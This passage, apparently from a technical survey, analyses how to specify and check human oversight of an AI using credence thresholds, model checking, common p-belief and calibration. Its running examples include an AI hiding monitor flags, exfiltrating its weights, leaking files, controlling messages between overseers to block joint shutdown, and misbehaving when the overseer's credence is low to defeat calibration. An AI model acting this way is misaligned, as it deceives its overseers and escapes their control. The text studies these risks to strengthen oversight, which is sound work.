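Huang and Kwiatkowska instead restrict the facts to those that have the same value at the start of every run and change at most once, such as "the component has failed". They report that, for one overseer with perfect recall, checking whether credence in such a fact comes arbitrarily close to 1 is PSPACE-complete, including when this condition is part of a larger formula about time. This result covers their limit-sure requirement for fault detectors.

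The algorithm tracks the states that the overseer considers possible and looks for a trap, a group of failure-free states that the system cannot leave once it enters. If there is a trap, some doubt about the failure remains forever. If there is none, the algorithm reports that the doubt shrinks toward zero. It requires only a list of the possible transitions, not their exact probabilities.

Some failures of an AI system fit the restriction. Once an AI has copied its weights to an outside server or deleted the only backup, it will always be true that it did. Warrant in the original running example does not fit, because one task may warrant intervention and the next may not. The designer could substitute the permanent fact "at least one task that warranted intervention has gone ahead", but this makes the requirement almost empty, because the overseer's credence in that fact approaches 1 even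 if the AI suppresses every report. If 10% of tasks warrant intervention and all of them go ahead, an overseer who receives no reports is 99% sure of the fact after 44 tasks.

Noisy reports are another problem. Suppose the AI that may be faulty develops the fault, if at all, at the first step, so that every run starts the same way. A faulty AI could then receive clean reports forever. This run has probability zero, but the requirement covers every possible run, and here the credence in the fault falls toward 0, so the requirement is false. Yet the algorithm, as published, appears to accept the system. A sound AI can receive either report at any step, so some probability always escapes and there is no trap. The algorithm doesn't account for the probability of a faulty AI shrinking even faster after each clean report. Huang and Kwiatkowska leave out most of the algorithm's details, and a fuller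 version may deal with this. For now, it is safer to rely on the result only when the overseer's observations don't depend on chance.

A more reasonable requirement would ask for detection with probability 1 and ignore runs like that one. This question belongs to the study of *diagnosability*, which asks whether a system's failures always come to light. Huang (2013), in *Diagnosability in Concurrent Probabilistic Systems*, compares four versions for permanent failures and an observer with perfect recall. The last column shows whether the honest monitor passes when the fault is permanent:

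| What must happen after a failure | Huang's complexity result | Honest monitor |
|---|---|---|
| On every run, the overseer eventually knows | NL-complete (very little memory needed) | Fails |
| With probability 1, the overseer eventually knows | PTIME-complete (polynomial time) | Fails |
| On every run, credence comes arbitrarily close to 1 | In PSPACE | Fails |
| With probability 1, credence comes arbitrarily close to 1 | Left open | Passes |

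The honest monitor never gives certainty, so it fails both versions that require exact diagnosis and passes only the version whose complexity Huang leaves open.

The polynomial-time result also looks doubtful. Huang's algorithm pairs a failing run with a normal run that produces the same signals, then searches for pairs that stay matched whatever happens next. Suppose a system emits one of two signals at random at every step, whether or not it has failed. Nobody could diagnose the failure, but the signals of any given pair soon differ, so the algorithm finds no lasting match and wrongly classifies the system as diagnosable.

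An overseer with a fixed tolerance needs only *ε-approximate* diagnosis, in which credence in the failure eventually reaches 1−ε for one chosen ε. This requirement is weaker but not obviously easier to check, because whether credence reaches a fixed threshold depends on the exact probabilities. Neither Huang nor Huang and Kwiatkowska give an algorithm for checking it.

### Fixed horizons and sampling

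Perfect recall is manageable if the check covers a fixed number of steps, because the number of possible report sequences is then finite. Huang, Luo and van der Meyden (2011), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge*, built such a check into MCK, a model checker for knowledge and time. It handles Markov chains and formulas about one agent's knowledge and credence after a given number of steps. PRISM can also compute conditional probabilities, but the user has to write a formula for each sequence of reports. For twenty reports with two possible values each, that means over a million formulas, whereas MCK covers all the sequences at once.

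One of their examples shows why thresholds are useful. In the dining cryptographers protocol, diners compare secret coin tosses to find out whether one of them paid the bill, without revealing who. A check based on knowledge tests only whether the others can rule anyone out, so it passes even if one diner is 99.9% sure who paid. Huang and colleagues checked credences instead. With four cryptographers, fair coins and equal chances of having paid, no one else's credence that the true payer had paid could exceed 50%. It could exceed 50% with coins biased 3 to 1, and 90% with coins biased 11 to 1.

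MCK's running time depends heavily on the structure of the model. In this protocol it grew exponentially with the number of cryptographers, and the experiments stopped at six. In a protocol for exchanging secret messages, MCK handled more than 10⁷³ states because its data structure stores repeated parts of the calculation only once. The running time doubled with roughly every four bits added to the message, whereas listing every state would have multiplied the work by at least 128 for each added bit.

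A designer could check a permission requirement over the first 50 tasks by running MCK once for each step. The results would not cover task 51 or later tasks, so the guarantee would not apply to an AI that waits until then to act.

*Statistical model checking* simulates random runs of a model and counts how often a formula is true, which avoids exploring the whole model. Ramesh and Rao, in *Statistical Model Checking for Probabilistic Temporal Epistemic Logics*, apply the same idea to knowledge. Their algorithm samples states that look the same to the agent, and reports that the agent knows φ if φ is true in every sampled state. They found that this was much faster and lost only 1–2% in accuracy for most of the operators they tested.

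The algorithm never misses knowledge that an agent has, but it can report knowledge that the agent lacks, which is the dangerous kind of error for an oversight requirement. In the original running example, 10 of the 865 tasks with clean reports warrant intervention. A checker that sampled 100 of these 865 tasks at random would have a 31% chance of seeing only safe ones and wrongly concluding that the overseer knows a clean report means safety.

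Sampling works better for credence than for knowledge, because missing a few rare states barely changes an average. With 10,000 simulated clean reports, the estimated credence in warrant would usually be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true 1.2%, far below a tolerance of 5%. But the sampler must draw states according to the system's probabilities. Ramesh and Rao draw states uniformly, which is enough to look for exceptions to knowledge but would give an unweighted count instead of a credence.

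Simulation works poorly for rare local states. If the overseer remembers everything, each history of reports may occur only once in millions of runs, leaving too few examples to estimate a credence from. Simulation also requires a fixed policy for the AI, so it can't show that a requirement holds under every policy.

### Every check needs a correct model of the AI

All of these methods check a model, and the result applies to the real system only if the model is accurate. For the permission requirement, the model has to describe how often tasks warrant intervention, how the monitor responds, what the AI can observe and how it can alter the reports. The designer can't read transition probabilities directly from a large neural network, so they have to estimate them from tests or make assumptions.

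A designer can at least check how far off an estimate can be before a requirement fails. The honest monitor misses 10% of warranted tasks. If it missed 45%, the credence in warrant after a clean report would be exactly 5%, the most the permission requirement allows. The requirement therefore holds for every miss rate up to 45%, which leaves plenty of room for ordinary measurement errors. It fails if the AI can turn every flag into a clean report, because the miss rate is then 100%. The model checker can't test whether the AI can do this, so the designer has to build an assumption about it into the model.

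## What does a credence threshold guarantee?

Most specifications restrict what an agent does without mentioning what it knows. For example, a bank may require its cash machines to pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, points out that this rule also restricts knowledge. A machine that loses its connection to the bank has to turn away even a rich customer, because it can't tell her apart from someone with an empty account. Moses calls the general rule the *knowledge of preconditions principle*: if a condition must be true whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must know that the condition is true whenever it performs the action.

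To prove this, suppose the agent acts without knowing that the condition is true. By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible situation in which the agent has the same local state and the condition is false. If the agent's local state determines whether it acts, it also acts in that situation and breaks the rule.

The principle explains where the knowledge invariant comes from. If the overseer must stop every task that warrants intervention, any task they let through must be safe, so they must know that it is safe. They don't need to know that intervention is warranted when they intervene, because they could meet this requirement by stopping everything. If they must also never stop a safe task, they must know that intervention is warranted each time they intervene. Together, the two rules require the overseer to intervene exactly when it is warranted, which implies the knowledge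 invariant even though neither rule mentions knowledge.

So a designer who gives up the invariant also has to accept some mistaken actions by the overseer, and needs to know how the rate of these mistakes relates to the overseer's credence.

### The success rate equals the average credence

Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, generalize the principle to requirements that a condition be true with probability at least p when the agent performs an action. In oversight, the action could be approving a task, the condition could be that the task is safe, and p could be 1−ε. They fix everyone's policy in advance and define credence as in PLTLK.

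In their main example, Alice and Bob try to fire at the same moment. Once Alice has the signal to go, she sends Bob two messages, each of which gets lost with probability 10%. Bob fires if at least one of them arrives. He also replies "yes" or "no" to tell Alice whether he will fire, and this reply also gets lost with probability 10%. Alice fires no matter what she hears. The specification requires a probability of at least 95% that both fire, given that Alice does. The actual probability is 99%, because Bob misses both messages only 1% of the time.

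| What Alice hears | Probability | Her credence that Bob will fire |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

With probability 0.009, Alice fires while certain that Bob won't, yet the pair easily meet their specification. Her average credence when she fires is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which equals the success rate.

Zamir and Moses prove that the success rate equals the average credence, provided that an independence assumption, described below, holds. The agent's credence in a local state is, by definition, the share of cases with that local state in which the condition is true. The two are equal because both are the average of these shares, weighted by how often the agent acts in each local state.

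The running example works the same way. An overseer who approves only tasks with clean reports has a credence of 98.8% that each one is safe, and 98.8% of the approved tasks are safe. An overseer who approves everything has a credence of 98.8% in 86.5% of cases and 1/3 in the rest. The average credence is 90%, which is also the share of all tasks that are safe.

It follows that if the overseer's credence that a task is safe is at least 1−ε every time they approve one, then their average credence across approved tasks is at least 1−ε, and so is the share of approved tasks that are safe. This is the basic guarantee of the permission requirement.

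The theorem also shows that an agent can raise its success rate by not acting when its credence is low. If Alice holds fire after a "no", the probability that both fire, given that she does, rises from 0.99 to 0.99899. She loses nothing by this, because Bob was not going to fire anyway, but an overseer usually does lose something. Stopping every flagged task raises the share of approved tasks that are safe from 90% to 98.8%, but it also blocks 45 safe tasks in every 1,000.

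The guarantee limits the share of approved tasks that are dangerous, but it can still allow the overseer to approve every dangerous task. Suppose 4% of tasks are dangerous and there is no monitor. The overseer's credence that any given task is safe is 96%, which is enough for a tolerance of 5%, so it may approve every task, including all the dangerous ones. Mistakes then make up 4% of its approvals, which is within the tolerance.

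### How often must the overseer be confident?

An auditor who can see outcomes but not the overseer's evidence can't infer from 95% of approved tasks being safe that the overseer's credence was usually at least 95%. The credence must have reached 95% at least once, since the numbers in a list can't all be below their average, but Zamir and Moses show that this may have happened arbitrarily rarely.

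The following example adapts their construction. Suppose 95% of tasks are safe and the overseer approves every task. The monitor sends an all-clear for 1% of tasks, and only ever for safe ones. It sends the same uninformative message for the other 99%. After an all-clear, the overseer is certain that the task is safe. After the uninformative message, their credence that it is safe is 94/99, or about 94.95%. So 95% of approved tasks are safe, but the overseer's credence is below the 95% threshold in 99% of approvals.

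The shortfall in this example is tiny, and a high success rate limits how often credence can fall far below it. Zamir and Moses prove that if the success rate is at least 1−δε, the agent's credence is at least 1−ε in at least a 1−δ share of the cases in which it acts. If credence fell below 1−ε in more than a share δ of those cases, each would carry a risk of error greater than ε, so the overall error rate would exceed δε, contradicting the assumption.

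An error rate of 1% therefore guarantees all of the following at once:

| Credence of at least | In at least this share of actions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% |
| 98% | 50% |

When δ equals ε, a success rate of 1−ε² requires a credence of at least 1−ε in at least a 1−ε share of cases. The agent then "probably approximately knows" that the condition is true, hence the paper's title. When ε = 0, this becomes a version of Moses's original principle, in which an agent that never acts wrongly has a credence of 1 every time it acts.

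Because of the square, an auditor needs a lot of data to learn about an overseer this way. To infer a credence of 95% in 95% of approvals, the auditor needs a success rate of 99.75%, or at most one mistake in 400. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, they would have to see about 1,200 approved tasks in a row without a mistake. For a credence of 99% in 99% of approvals, the limit is one mistake in 10,000.

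Even then, the auditor learns about the overseer's evidence but not their state of mind. An overseer who looked at every report but approved each task out of habit would get the same score as one who thought hard about the reports, if both approved the same tasks.

### When approval changes what the AI does

The independence condition is that, given the agent's local state, the truth of the condition doesn't depend on whether the agent acts. Zamir and Moses use a deliberately artificial case to show how this can fail. An agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to act, and the condition is "I am not acting". Before the toss, the agent's credence in the condition is 1/2, but the condition is false whenever the agent acts. They add that the problem also arises in more natural situations, such as when the action is sending a message and the condition concerns what the recipient does later.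 Approving an AI's request is an action of that kind.

Suppose an AI asks for network access, and the condition is that it won't leak a certain file during the session. In 10% of cases, the AI would leak the file if given access, and it can't leak it without access. All requests look the same, and the overseer approves half of them at random. Before the overseer decides, the probability of a leak is 10% × 1/2 = 5%, so their credence that there will be no leak is 95%. This meets the threshold for a tolerance of 5%, but 10% of the approved sessions end in a leak, which is twice the tolerance.

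This happens because the overseer's decision is random and the condition depends on events that come after it. Zamir and Moses prove that removing either feature restores independence. If the overseer approved every such request, their credence that there will be no leak would be 90%, and the permission requirement would correctly rule out approval.

People rarely approve requests at random, but a monitoring model that samples its answers may well approve one request and refuse an identical one. The designer could make the model's decisions deterministic, but it is simpler to rephrase the condition as "the AI would not leak the file if it had access". If the AI's disposition is already settled when the overseer decides, whether this condition holds is a fact about the present, and the overseer's credence in it is 90% whether they approve the request or refuse it.

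Rephrasing the condition also avoids a contradiction. Suppose a deterministic overseer follows the rule "approve exactly when the credence that there will be no leak is at least 95%". If they refuse, there will certainly be no leak, so the rule requires them to approve. If they approve, their credence is only 90%, so the rule requires them to refuse. The permission requirement doesn't create this contradiction because it only limits when they may approve and never requires them to.

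The overseer still needs a way to arrive at the figure of 90%. A long record of refusing the AI's requests for access is no evidence about what it would do with access, because it could not have leaked anything in those sessions.

### High credence can be false

If an overseer knows that a task is safe, then it is safe, but an overseer can have a high credence that a task is safe when it isn't. In the running example, the ten bad tasks with clean reports look exactly like the 855 good ones to the overseer, so reading the same reports more carefully won't help it tell them apart.

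Criminal courts face the same problem. Moses observes that if a legal system must jail only the guilty, judges must know that a defendant is guilty before convicting. The actual standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, which Zamir and Moses suggest reading as a very strong belief. If that means a credence of at least 99%, up to one convict in a hundred could be innocent even if every judge followed the rule.

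If a specification requires the overseer to have knowledge, a single approved task that turns out badly shows that someone violated it, whereas under a credence threshold the same outcome is compatible with full compliance. To tell whether the threshold was violated, an investigator has to work out what the overseer's credence should have been or look at many cases together. Among 865 tasks that the honest monitor reports as clean, ten bad ones are expected, but thirty would be strong evidence that something had changed.

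### Small risks add up

As the example of the two file changes showed, two claims can each meet a threshold even though their conjunction does not. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) gives this as the reason why several notions that coincide for certain knowledge differ for high credence. If two claims each have a credence of at least p, their conjunction still has a credence of at least 2p−1, so two claims at 95% guarantee at least 90% for the pair. In general, the probability that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each claim is false.

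Philosophers discuss this problem through two paradoxes. In the *lottery paradox*, a thousand people each hold one ticket, and exactly one ticket will win. Our credence that any given ticket will lose is 99.9%. If a credence that high is enough for belief, and we may combine our beliefs, we should believe that no ticket will win, even though we are certain that one will.

The twenty file changes mentioned earlier, exactly one of which was bad, are a lottery of this kind. Each change meets the threshold, but an AI that makes all of them is certain to make the bad one.

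In the *preface paradox*, an author believes every statement in their book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes, because there are many statements and each has a small chance of being wrong. Anyone who supervises a long series of tasks is ordinarily in the same position.

After a clean report from the honest monitor, a task still has a 1.2% chance of being unsafe. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 tasks with clean reports is unsafe is 1 − (855/865)¹⁰⁰, or about 69%. The chance passes 50% at 60 tasks and 95% at 258. An overseer who has approved 100 such tasks should be 98.8% confident in each approval and also fairly confident that at least one of them was a mistake.

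The 69% figure assumes that the misses are independent. If a single hidden defect caused them all, the chance of any miss in 100 tasks might be only 1.2%, but then all 100 would be misses. If a miss on one task made misses on others less likely, at least one miss could be certain. The expected number of misses is about 1.16 in every case. A credence threshold limits this expected number, but it doesn't determine whether the misses are spread out or occur together.

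Zamir and Moses's theorems don't address accumulation, because they assume that an agent performs a given action at most once in a run. Zamir and Moses note that numbering the actions avoids this limit, since "the third approval" then counts as an action of its own. The theorems then apply to each approval separately, but they don't address the chance that at least one goes wrong.

Whether accumulated misses matter depends on the harm they do. The 5% tolerance was based on one bad task cancelling the value of nineteen good ones. Over 865 tasks with clean reports, the human gains 855 units from the good tasks and loses 190 from the ten bad ones. Some misses are almost certain, but the human is far better off than if they had stopped every task.

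If one miss could do irreversible damage, for example because the AI copies its weights to an outside server, the designer should apply the tolerance to the whole series of reports. To keep the chance of any miss in 100 clean reports below 5%, the risk after each report can be at most about 0.05%. The honest monitor misses 10% of warranted tasks and would have to miss no more than about 0.44% to meet this standard.

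### Several overseers who must act together

Sometimes one overseer can't intervene alone. Suppose copies of an AI run in two data centers managed by different overseers, and shutting down one copy would give the other time to react. The overseers must either shut down both copies at the same moment or leave both running.

Under Moses's principle, if the first overseer may act only when the second does, the first must know that the second is acting. The second may act only if intervention is warranted, so it must know that intervention is warranted. The first must therefore know that the second knows this, the second must know that the first knows that, and so on. Moses proves that simultaneous actions require *common knowledge* of their preconditions, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

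Messages that may get lost cannot establish common knowledge. In the classic example, the *coordinated attack problem*, two generals can win only by attacking together and have to communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* contains a proof that, under any correct protocol, the attack is common knowledge whenever it takes place. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) describe an exchange in which the first general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends word, the second confirms, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so if neither general will risk attacking alone, they never attack, however many messages get through.

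The probabilistic substitute for common knowledge is *common p-belief*, which Monderer and Samet (1989) introduced in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A claim is common p-belief if everyone's credence in it is at least p, everyone's credence that this is so is at least p, and so on. Checking this endless list is impractical, but Monderer and Samet showed that a claim is common p-belief exactly when some event F is occurring such that, whenever F occurs, everyone has a credence of at least p in F and a credence of at least p in the claim.

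Suppose the honest monitor sends each flag to two overseers, and each of their screens independently fails to show it 5% of the time. An overseer who sees a flag has 95% credence that the other sees it too, and 2/3 credence that the task warrants intervention. Both numbers are at least 2/3, so whenever both screens show the flag, it is common 2/3-belief that the task warrants intervention. This is never common knowledge, partly because neither overseer can rule out that the other's screen has failed.

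A specification has to state the requirement in exactly this form. "Everyone knows that everyone knows" is interchangeable with single chains, such as "the first overseer knows that the second knows that the first knows", only when knowledge is certain and not when it is replaced with credence thresholds. Morris shows that a claim can almost always satisfy every chain at a credence of, say, 99% and yet never be common p-belief even at 51%.

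More communication can also make common p-belief harder to reach. Suppose each messenger has a 1% chance of getting lost, which is less than the chance that the enemy is prepared. If the first general sends one message and nobody confirms it, then whenever it arrives, the generals have common 0.99-belief that the enemy is unprepared, because the first general is 99% confident that the message arrived and the second is certain.

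Once the endless confirmations are added, the first general's credence that the message arrived drops to just under 50% if no reply comes, because the message and the reply are almost equally likely to have been lost. The same happens to whichever general is waiting at any later stage. So for any p of 1/2 or more, the generals never have common p-belief that the enemy is unprepared, no matter how many messages arrive.

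Whether this loss matters depends on how the generals decide. Morris and Shin first consider generals who simply follow orders, where the first attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared and the second attacks on receiving at least one message. They succeed 99% of the time when the enemy is unprepared, without needing common p-belief. If each general instead weighs the risks for themselves, and attacking alone would be very bad for them, they may never attack. The second won't attack without a message, so the first won't attack without a confirmation, so the second won't attack without a further confirmation, and so on. For agents like these, approximate coordination requires common p-belief with p close to 1.

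This gives overseers a reason to agree in advance on a fixed rule, such as "stop whenever the flag appears", and to follow it without waiting to see whether the other side will. That may be hard for two companies that would each lose customers by stopping alone.

Common p-belief also limits how far overseers can openly disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Monderer and Samet showed that if the credences are only common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1−p). *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman 1993) lowered the limit to 1−p and gave an example that reaches it. At p = 0.95, two overseers can differ by at most five percentage points. If they differ by more, either they started from different probabilities or their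 credences are not common p-belief at that level.

An AI that carries the messages between its overseers may be able to choose which ones to lose, whereas the losses considered so far were accidental. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyzes an algorithm by Varghese and Lynch against an adversary that can block any message but can't read the contents. The algorithm runs for R rounds. One participant picks a secret number between 1 and R and includes it in every message. Each participant tracks how many layers of "everyone knows that everyone knows" the messages have established, and compares this level with the secret number to decide whether to act. The participants make different decisions only if the secret number equals one particular level. The adversary has to choose which messages to block without knowing the number, so the decisions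 differ with probability 1/R.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no algorithm can do better in this setting. Reducing the chance of disagreement to 1% therefore takes 100 rounds of messages, whereas Alice needed only two messages when losses were accidental. The algorithm guarantees joint action only if every message arrives. An AI that controls the channel could therefore prevent its overseers from stopping it together, although it could rarely trick one of them into acting alone.

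## What does calibration guarantee?

A credence threshold protects people only if the overseer's credences are accurate. An overseer who is 98.8% confident in every approval meets a 95% threshold, but if only 90% of the approved tasks are safe, the error rate is 10%, twice the 5% tolerance. A calibration requirement addresses this by comparing the overseer's credences with outcomes.

### Calibration and calibration error

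Pick a task at random and let C be the overseer's credence that it warrants intervention. The overseer is *calibrated* if, for every credence c that occurs,

P(w | C = c) = c

The *calibration error* is the average gap between the two sides, weighted by how often each credence occurs:

calibration error = Σ P(C = c) · |P(w | C = c) − c|

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the field, call this the *expected calibration error*.

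In the running example, an overseer with the honest monitor has a credence of 2/3 after a flag and 1.2% after a clean report. Both match the actual frequencies, so the calibration error is zero. Suppose another overseer sees the same reports but uses rough hunches of 50% after a flag and 4% after a clean report. The first hunch is off by 16.7 percentage points and applies to the 13.5% of reports that are flags. The second is off by 2.8 points and applies to the other 86.5%. Weighted by these shares, the calibration error is about 4.7 points.

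### Correct conditioning is always calibrated

Suppose the overseer's credence in each local state ℓ is P(w | ℓ), computed from a correct model, as in PLTLK with the AI's policy fixed. Take all the local states in which this credence equals c. In each of them, a fraction c of the cases warrant intervention, so the same is true of all of them together:

P(w | C = c) = Σ P(ℓ | C = c) · P(w | ℓ) = Σ P(ℓ | C = c) · c = c

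Both sums run over the local states with credence c. The overseer is therefore calibrated, whatever the system does.

In any logic that defines credence this way, every policy therefore meets a calibration requirement, even one that gives the overseer no information. For example, if the AI replaces every flag with a clean report, the logic sets the credence after a clean report to 10%, which is again the correct frequency.

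The calibration requirement is non-trivial only if the overseer's credence is a separate quantity that can be wrong, such as the number a human reviewer writes down, the output of a monitoring model, or the credences a designer stipulates in PATEL*. If the AI hides every flag, the stipulated credence of 1.2% has a calibration error of 8.8 points, so a calibration requirement can detect a manipulation that a credence threshold in the same logic misses.

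An overseer who is unsure of the AI's policy can also be miscalibrated. The earlier overseer, who was 90% sure of honest reporting and otherwise expected the AI to hide every flag, had a credence of about 2.2% after a clean report. That credence is right on average over the overseer's prior, but the AI follows only one of the two policies. If it hides flags, the true frequency is 10%.

Experience can correct this. If the AI keeps to one policy, fifty clean reports in a row make the overseer more than 99% sure that it is hiding flags, and their credence in warrant rises to about 9.9%. But this correction works only because the overseer had considered the AI's actual policy. Suppose the AI reports honestly for 100 tasks and then hides every flag. The first flag rules out the only dishonest policy the overseer had considered, so their credence after a clean report stays at 1.2% from then on.

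### One case can't show miscalibration

A model checker can find a single state that violates a credence threshold, but the outcome of one task cannot show that a credence of 1.2% was wrong. *The calibration question* (1984) accordingly treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, not of their opinion about a particular event.

A calibrated overseer's credences may not match the frequency of faults even over one complete run. Suppose an AI has a 10% probability of being faulty, any fault lasts for the whole deployment, and an overseer who receives no reports has a credence of 10% in the fault before each task. The overseer is calibrated across many such deployments, but within any one of them the AI is faulty on either 0% or 100% of tasks. A specification therefore has to define the population over which calibration is measured, such as the tasks within one deployment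 or many deployments of similar systems.

A log of 865 clean reports is too small to reliably distinguish a true rate of bad tasks of 1.2% from one of 0.8%. At 1.2%, the expected number of bad tasks is about ten, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising.

An overseer can also be calibrated over the whole population but not within parts of it. Suppose half of the clean reports concern code and half concern emails, and all ten misses are among the code reports. A credence of 1.2% matches the overall frequency of misses, but the frequency is 2.3% for code and zero for emails. Gopalan and Hu make the same point with a predictor of disease risk that is accurate for patients in general but not for those with a certain medical history. Calibration within each group is a stronger requirement.

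### Acting on calibrated credences leaves no regret

Calibration does give the overseer a precise guarantee. A *decision task* is a set of actions with a payoff for each combination of action and outcome. The *best response* to a credence c is the action with the highest expected payoff if the probability of warrant is c. Gopalan and Hu prove that if credences are calibrated, no other rule for turning them into actions has a higher average payoff than the best response in any decision task.

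The proof takes each credence c separately. A rule based only on the credence must treat all cases with credence c alike. A fraction c of those cases warrant intervention, so the best single response to them is the one that is best when intervention is warranted with probability c. No such rule can do better at any value of c, so none can do better overall.

With the earlier payoffs (1 for a safe task, −19 for a wrongly permitted one and 0 for a stopped one), the best response is to stop a task when the credence in warrant exceeds 5%. There are four fixed rules for responding to the two reports:

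| Rule | Value per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Approve after a clean report, stop after a flag | 665 |
| Stop everything | 0 |
| Approve everything | −1,000 |
| Approve after a flag, stop after a clean report | −1,665 |

An overseer best responds to a calibrated prediction by taking the action with the highest expected value at the stated credence. Looking back over many tasks, an overseer who always does this could not have done better by changing what they did at any credence. Economists call the possible gain from such changes *swap regret*. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) describes it as well established that swap regret shrinks toward zero for anyone who best responds to calibrated predictions.

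Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that credences must be calibrated if the best response to them is optimal in every decision task. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) adds that the best response also gives the best worst-case result for a cautious decision maker who knows only that the forecasts are calibrated.

With imperfect calibration, the average loss from trusting the credences is at most twice the calibration error multiplied by the range of payoffs. Suppose the AI hides every flag and the overseer still has a credence of 1.2%. The overseer approves everything and loses an average of one unit per task, whereas with the correct credence of 10% they would have stopped everything. This loss is within the bound of about 3.5 units per task, since payoffs range over 20 units and the calibration error is 8.8 percentage points.

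Calibration error thus sets an upper limit on the harm but does not measure it. The overseer who goes by hunches has a calibration error of 4.7 points but loses nothing, because 4% and 50% lie on the correct sides of the 5% threshold. When stakes are high, the limit provides little protection. If a bad task causes a loss of 1,000 units, a calibration error of just 0.1 points still allows a loss of about two units per task, which is twice what a safe task is worth.

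### Calibrated credences can be useless

The no-regret guarantee compares only rules that act on the overseer's credence. An overseer who ignores every report and always has a credence of 10% is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of tasks warrant intervention. Their best response is to stop every task, which earns nothing. They have no regret, since no rule based on this constant credence could do better, but an overseer who read the reports would have earned 665 units.

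The *Brier score* exposes this difference. It is the average of (credence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the task warranted intervention and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Take all the tasks with credence c and let f be the fraction of them that warrant intervention. Their average score is

(c − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first part comes from miscalibration and the second from mixing warranted and unwarranted tasks under the same credence. If q is the overall rate of warrant, averaging over all credences gives

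Brier score = reliability − resolution + q(1 − q)

*Reliability* is the average of (c − f)², so lower is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average of (f − q)², and it measures how well the credences separate warranted tasks from the rest. The last term is 0.09 in the running example, whatever the overseer does.

| Overseer | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Value per 1,000 tasks |
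|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct credence after each report | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 665 |
| 50% after a flag, 4% after a clean report | 4.7 points | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 665 |
| 10.1% after a flag, 9.9% after a clean report | 15.2 points | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Always 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Always 1.2%, because the AI hides every flag | 8.8 points | 0.008 | 0 | 0.098 | −1,000 |

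The overseer who always says 10% is calibrated, but those estimates are useless. A specification that required only a low calibration error would still favor that overseer over the one with hunches, whose estimates are useful despite being miscalibrated.

The middle row shows a further problem with calibration error, which can jump when credences barely change. Moving from 10% to 9.9% and 10.1% reveals which report the overseer saw, yet it raises the calibration error from zero to 15.2 points. Gopalan and Hu use a similar example to show that calibration error is discontinuous. Auditors often avoid this by grouping similar credences into bins, but the result can then depend heavily on where the bins begin and end. A specification that limits calibration error therefore has to fix the bins or use a smoother measure. The Brier score doesn't jump in this way, and here it improves slightly, from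 0.0900 to 0.0897.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. They also show that a good record of outcomes can repair poor calibration, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster said the same thing. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the whole reliability term, even if the outcomes follow no stable pattern. For the overseer with hunches, the method would turn 50% into about 67% and 4% into about 1.2%. It can't help the overseer who always says 10%, because their credences don't distinguish one case from another.

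The value of a given resolution depends on the stakes. If a bad task would cause a loss of more than 85.5 units, even a clean report is not enough to justify allowing the task, so the honest monitor has no value to the overseer. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves more generally that the same calibrated predictions need not be equally useful to every decision maker.

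### Being certain of one's own calibration

An overseer's confidence in their own calibration is no evidence of it. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who predicts an event each day and learns the outcome before making the next prediction. The forecaster is *coherent*, meaning that their credences obey the laws of probability and they update by conditioning. Dawid proved that any such forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. The same is true for any infinite selection of days, as long as each day is selected before its outcome is known.

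Roughly, the forecaster considers each forecast a fair bet, so they expect the difference between outcome and forecast to be zero on average, given everything they know so far. Over many days, they expect these differences to cancel out. But the probability of 1 comes from the forecaster's own beliefs, so it is the same however absurd those beliefs are. Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, gave the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent and so, by Dawid's theorem, is certain of being calibrated.

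Likewise, the overseer who saw an early flag and ruled out dishonest reporting remains certain of their calibration after the AI starts to hide flags. Dawid, however, identifies a case in which such confidence is justified. If the forecaster's model includes the process that generates the data, and the data are eventually enough to identify that process, then under mild conditions the forecasts become calibrated.

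Dawid found the theorem troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet coherent forecasters can't treat their own miscalibration as a possibility worth preparing for. It would even be incoherent for them to correct their forecasts after a bad record. He thought statistical systems avoid this dilemma because their users never regard them as infallible and can modify or discard them when their predictions fail. The designer of a monitoring model is also outside the system, and can take the same attitude and check the model's credences against outcomes.

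Dawid doubted that any coherent set of beliefs could guarantee calibration whatever happened, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. For example, any fixed forecasting rule will have a calibration error of at least 50 percentage points if the event happens whenever the forecast is below 50% and never happens otherwise. An AI that can predict its overseer's credence that it will misbehave could cause this by misbehaving exactly when that credence is below 50%.

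### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

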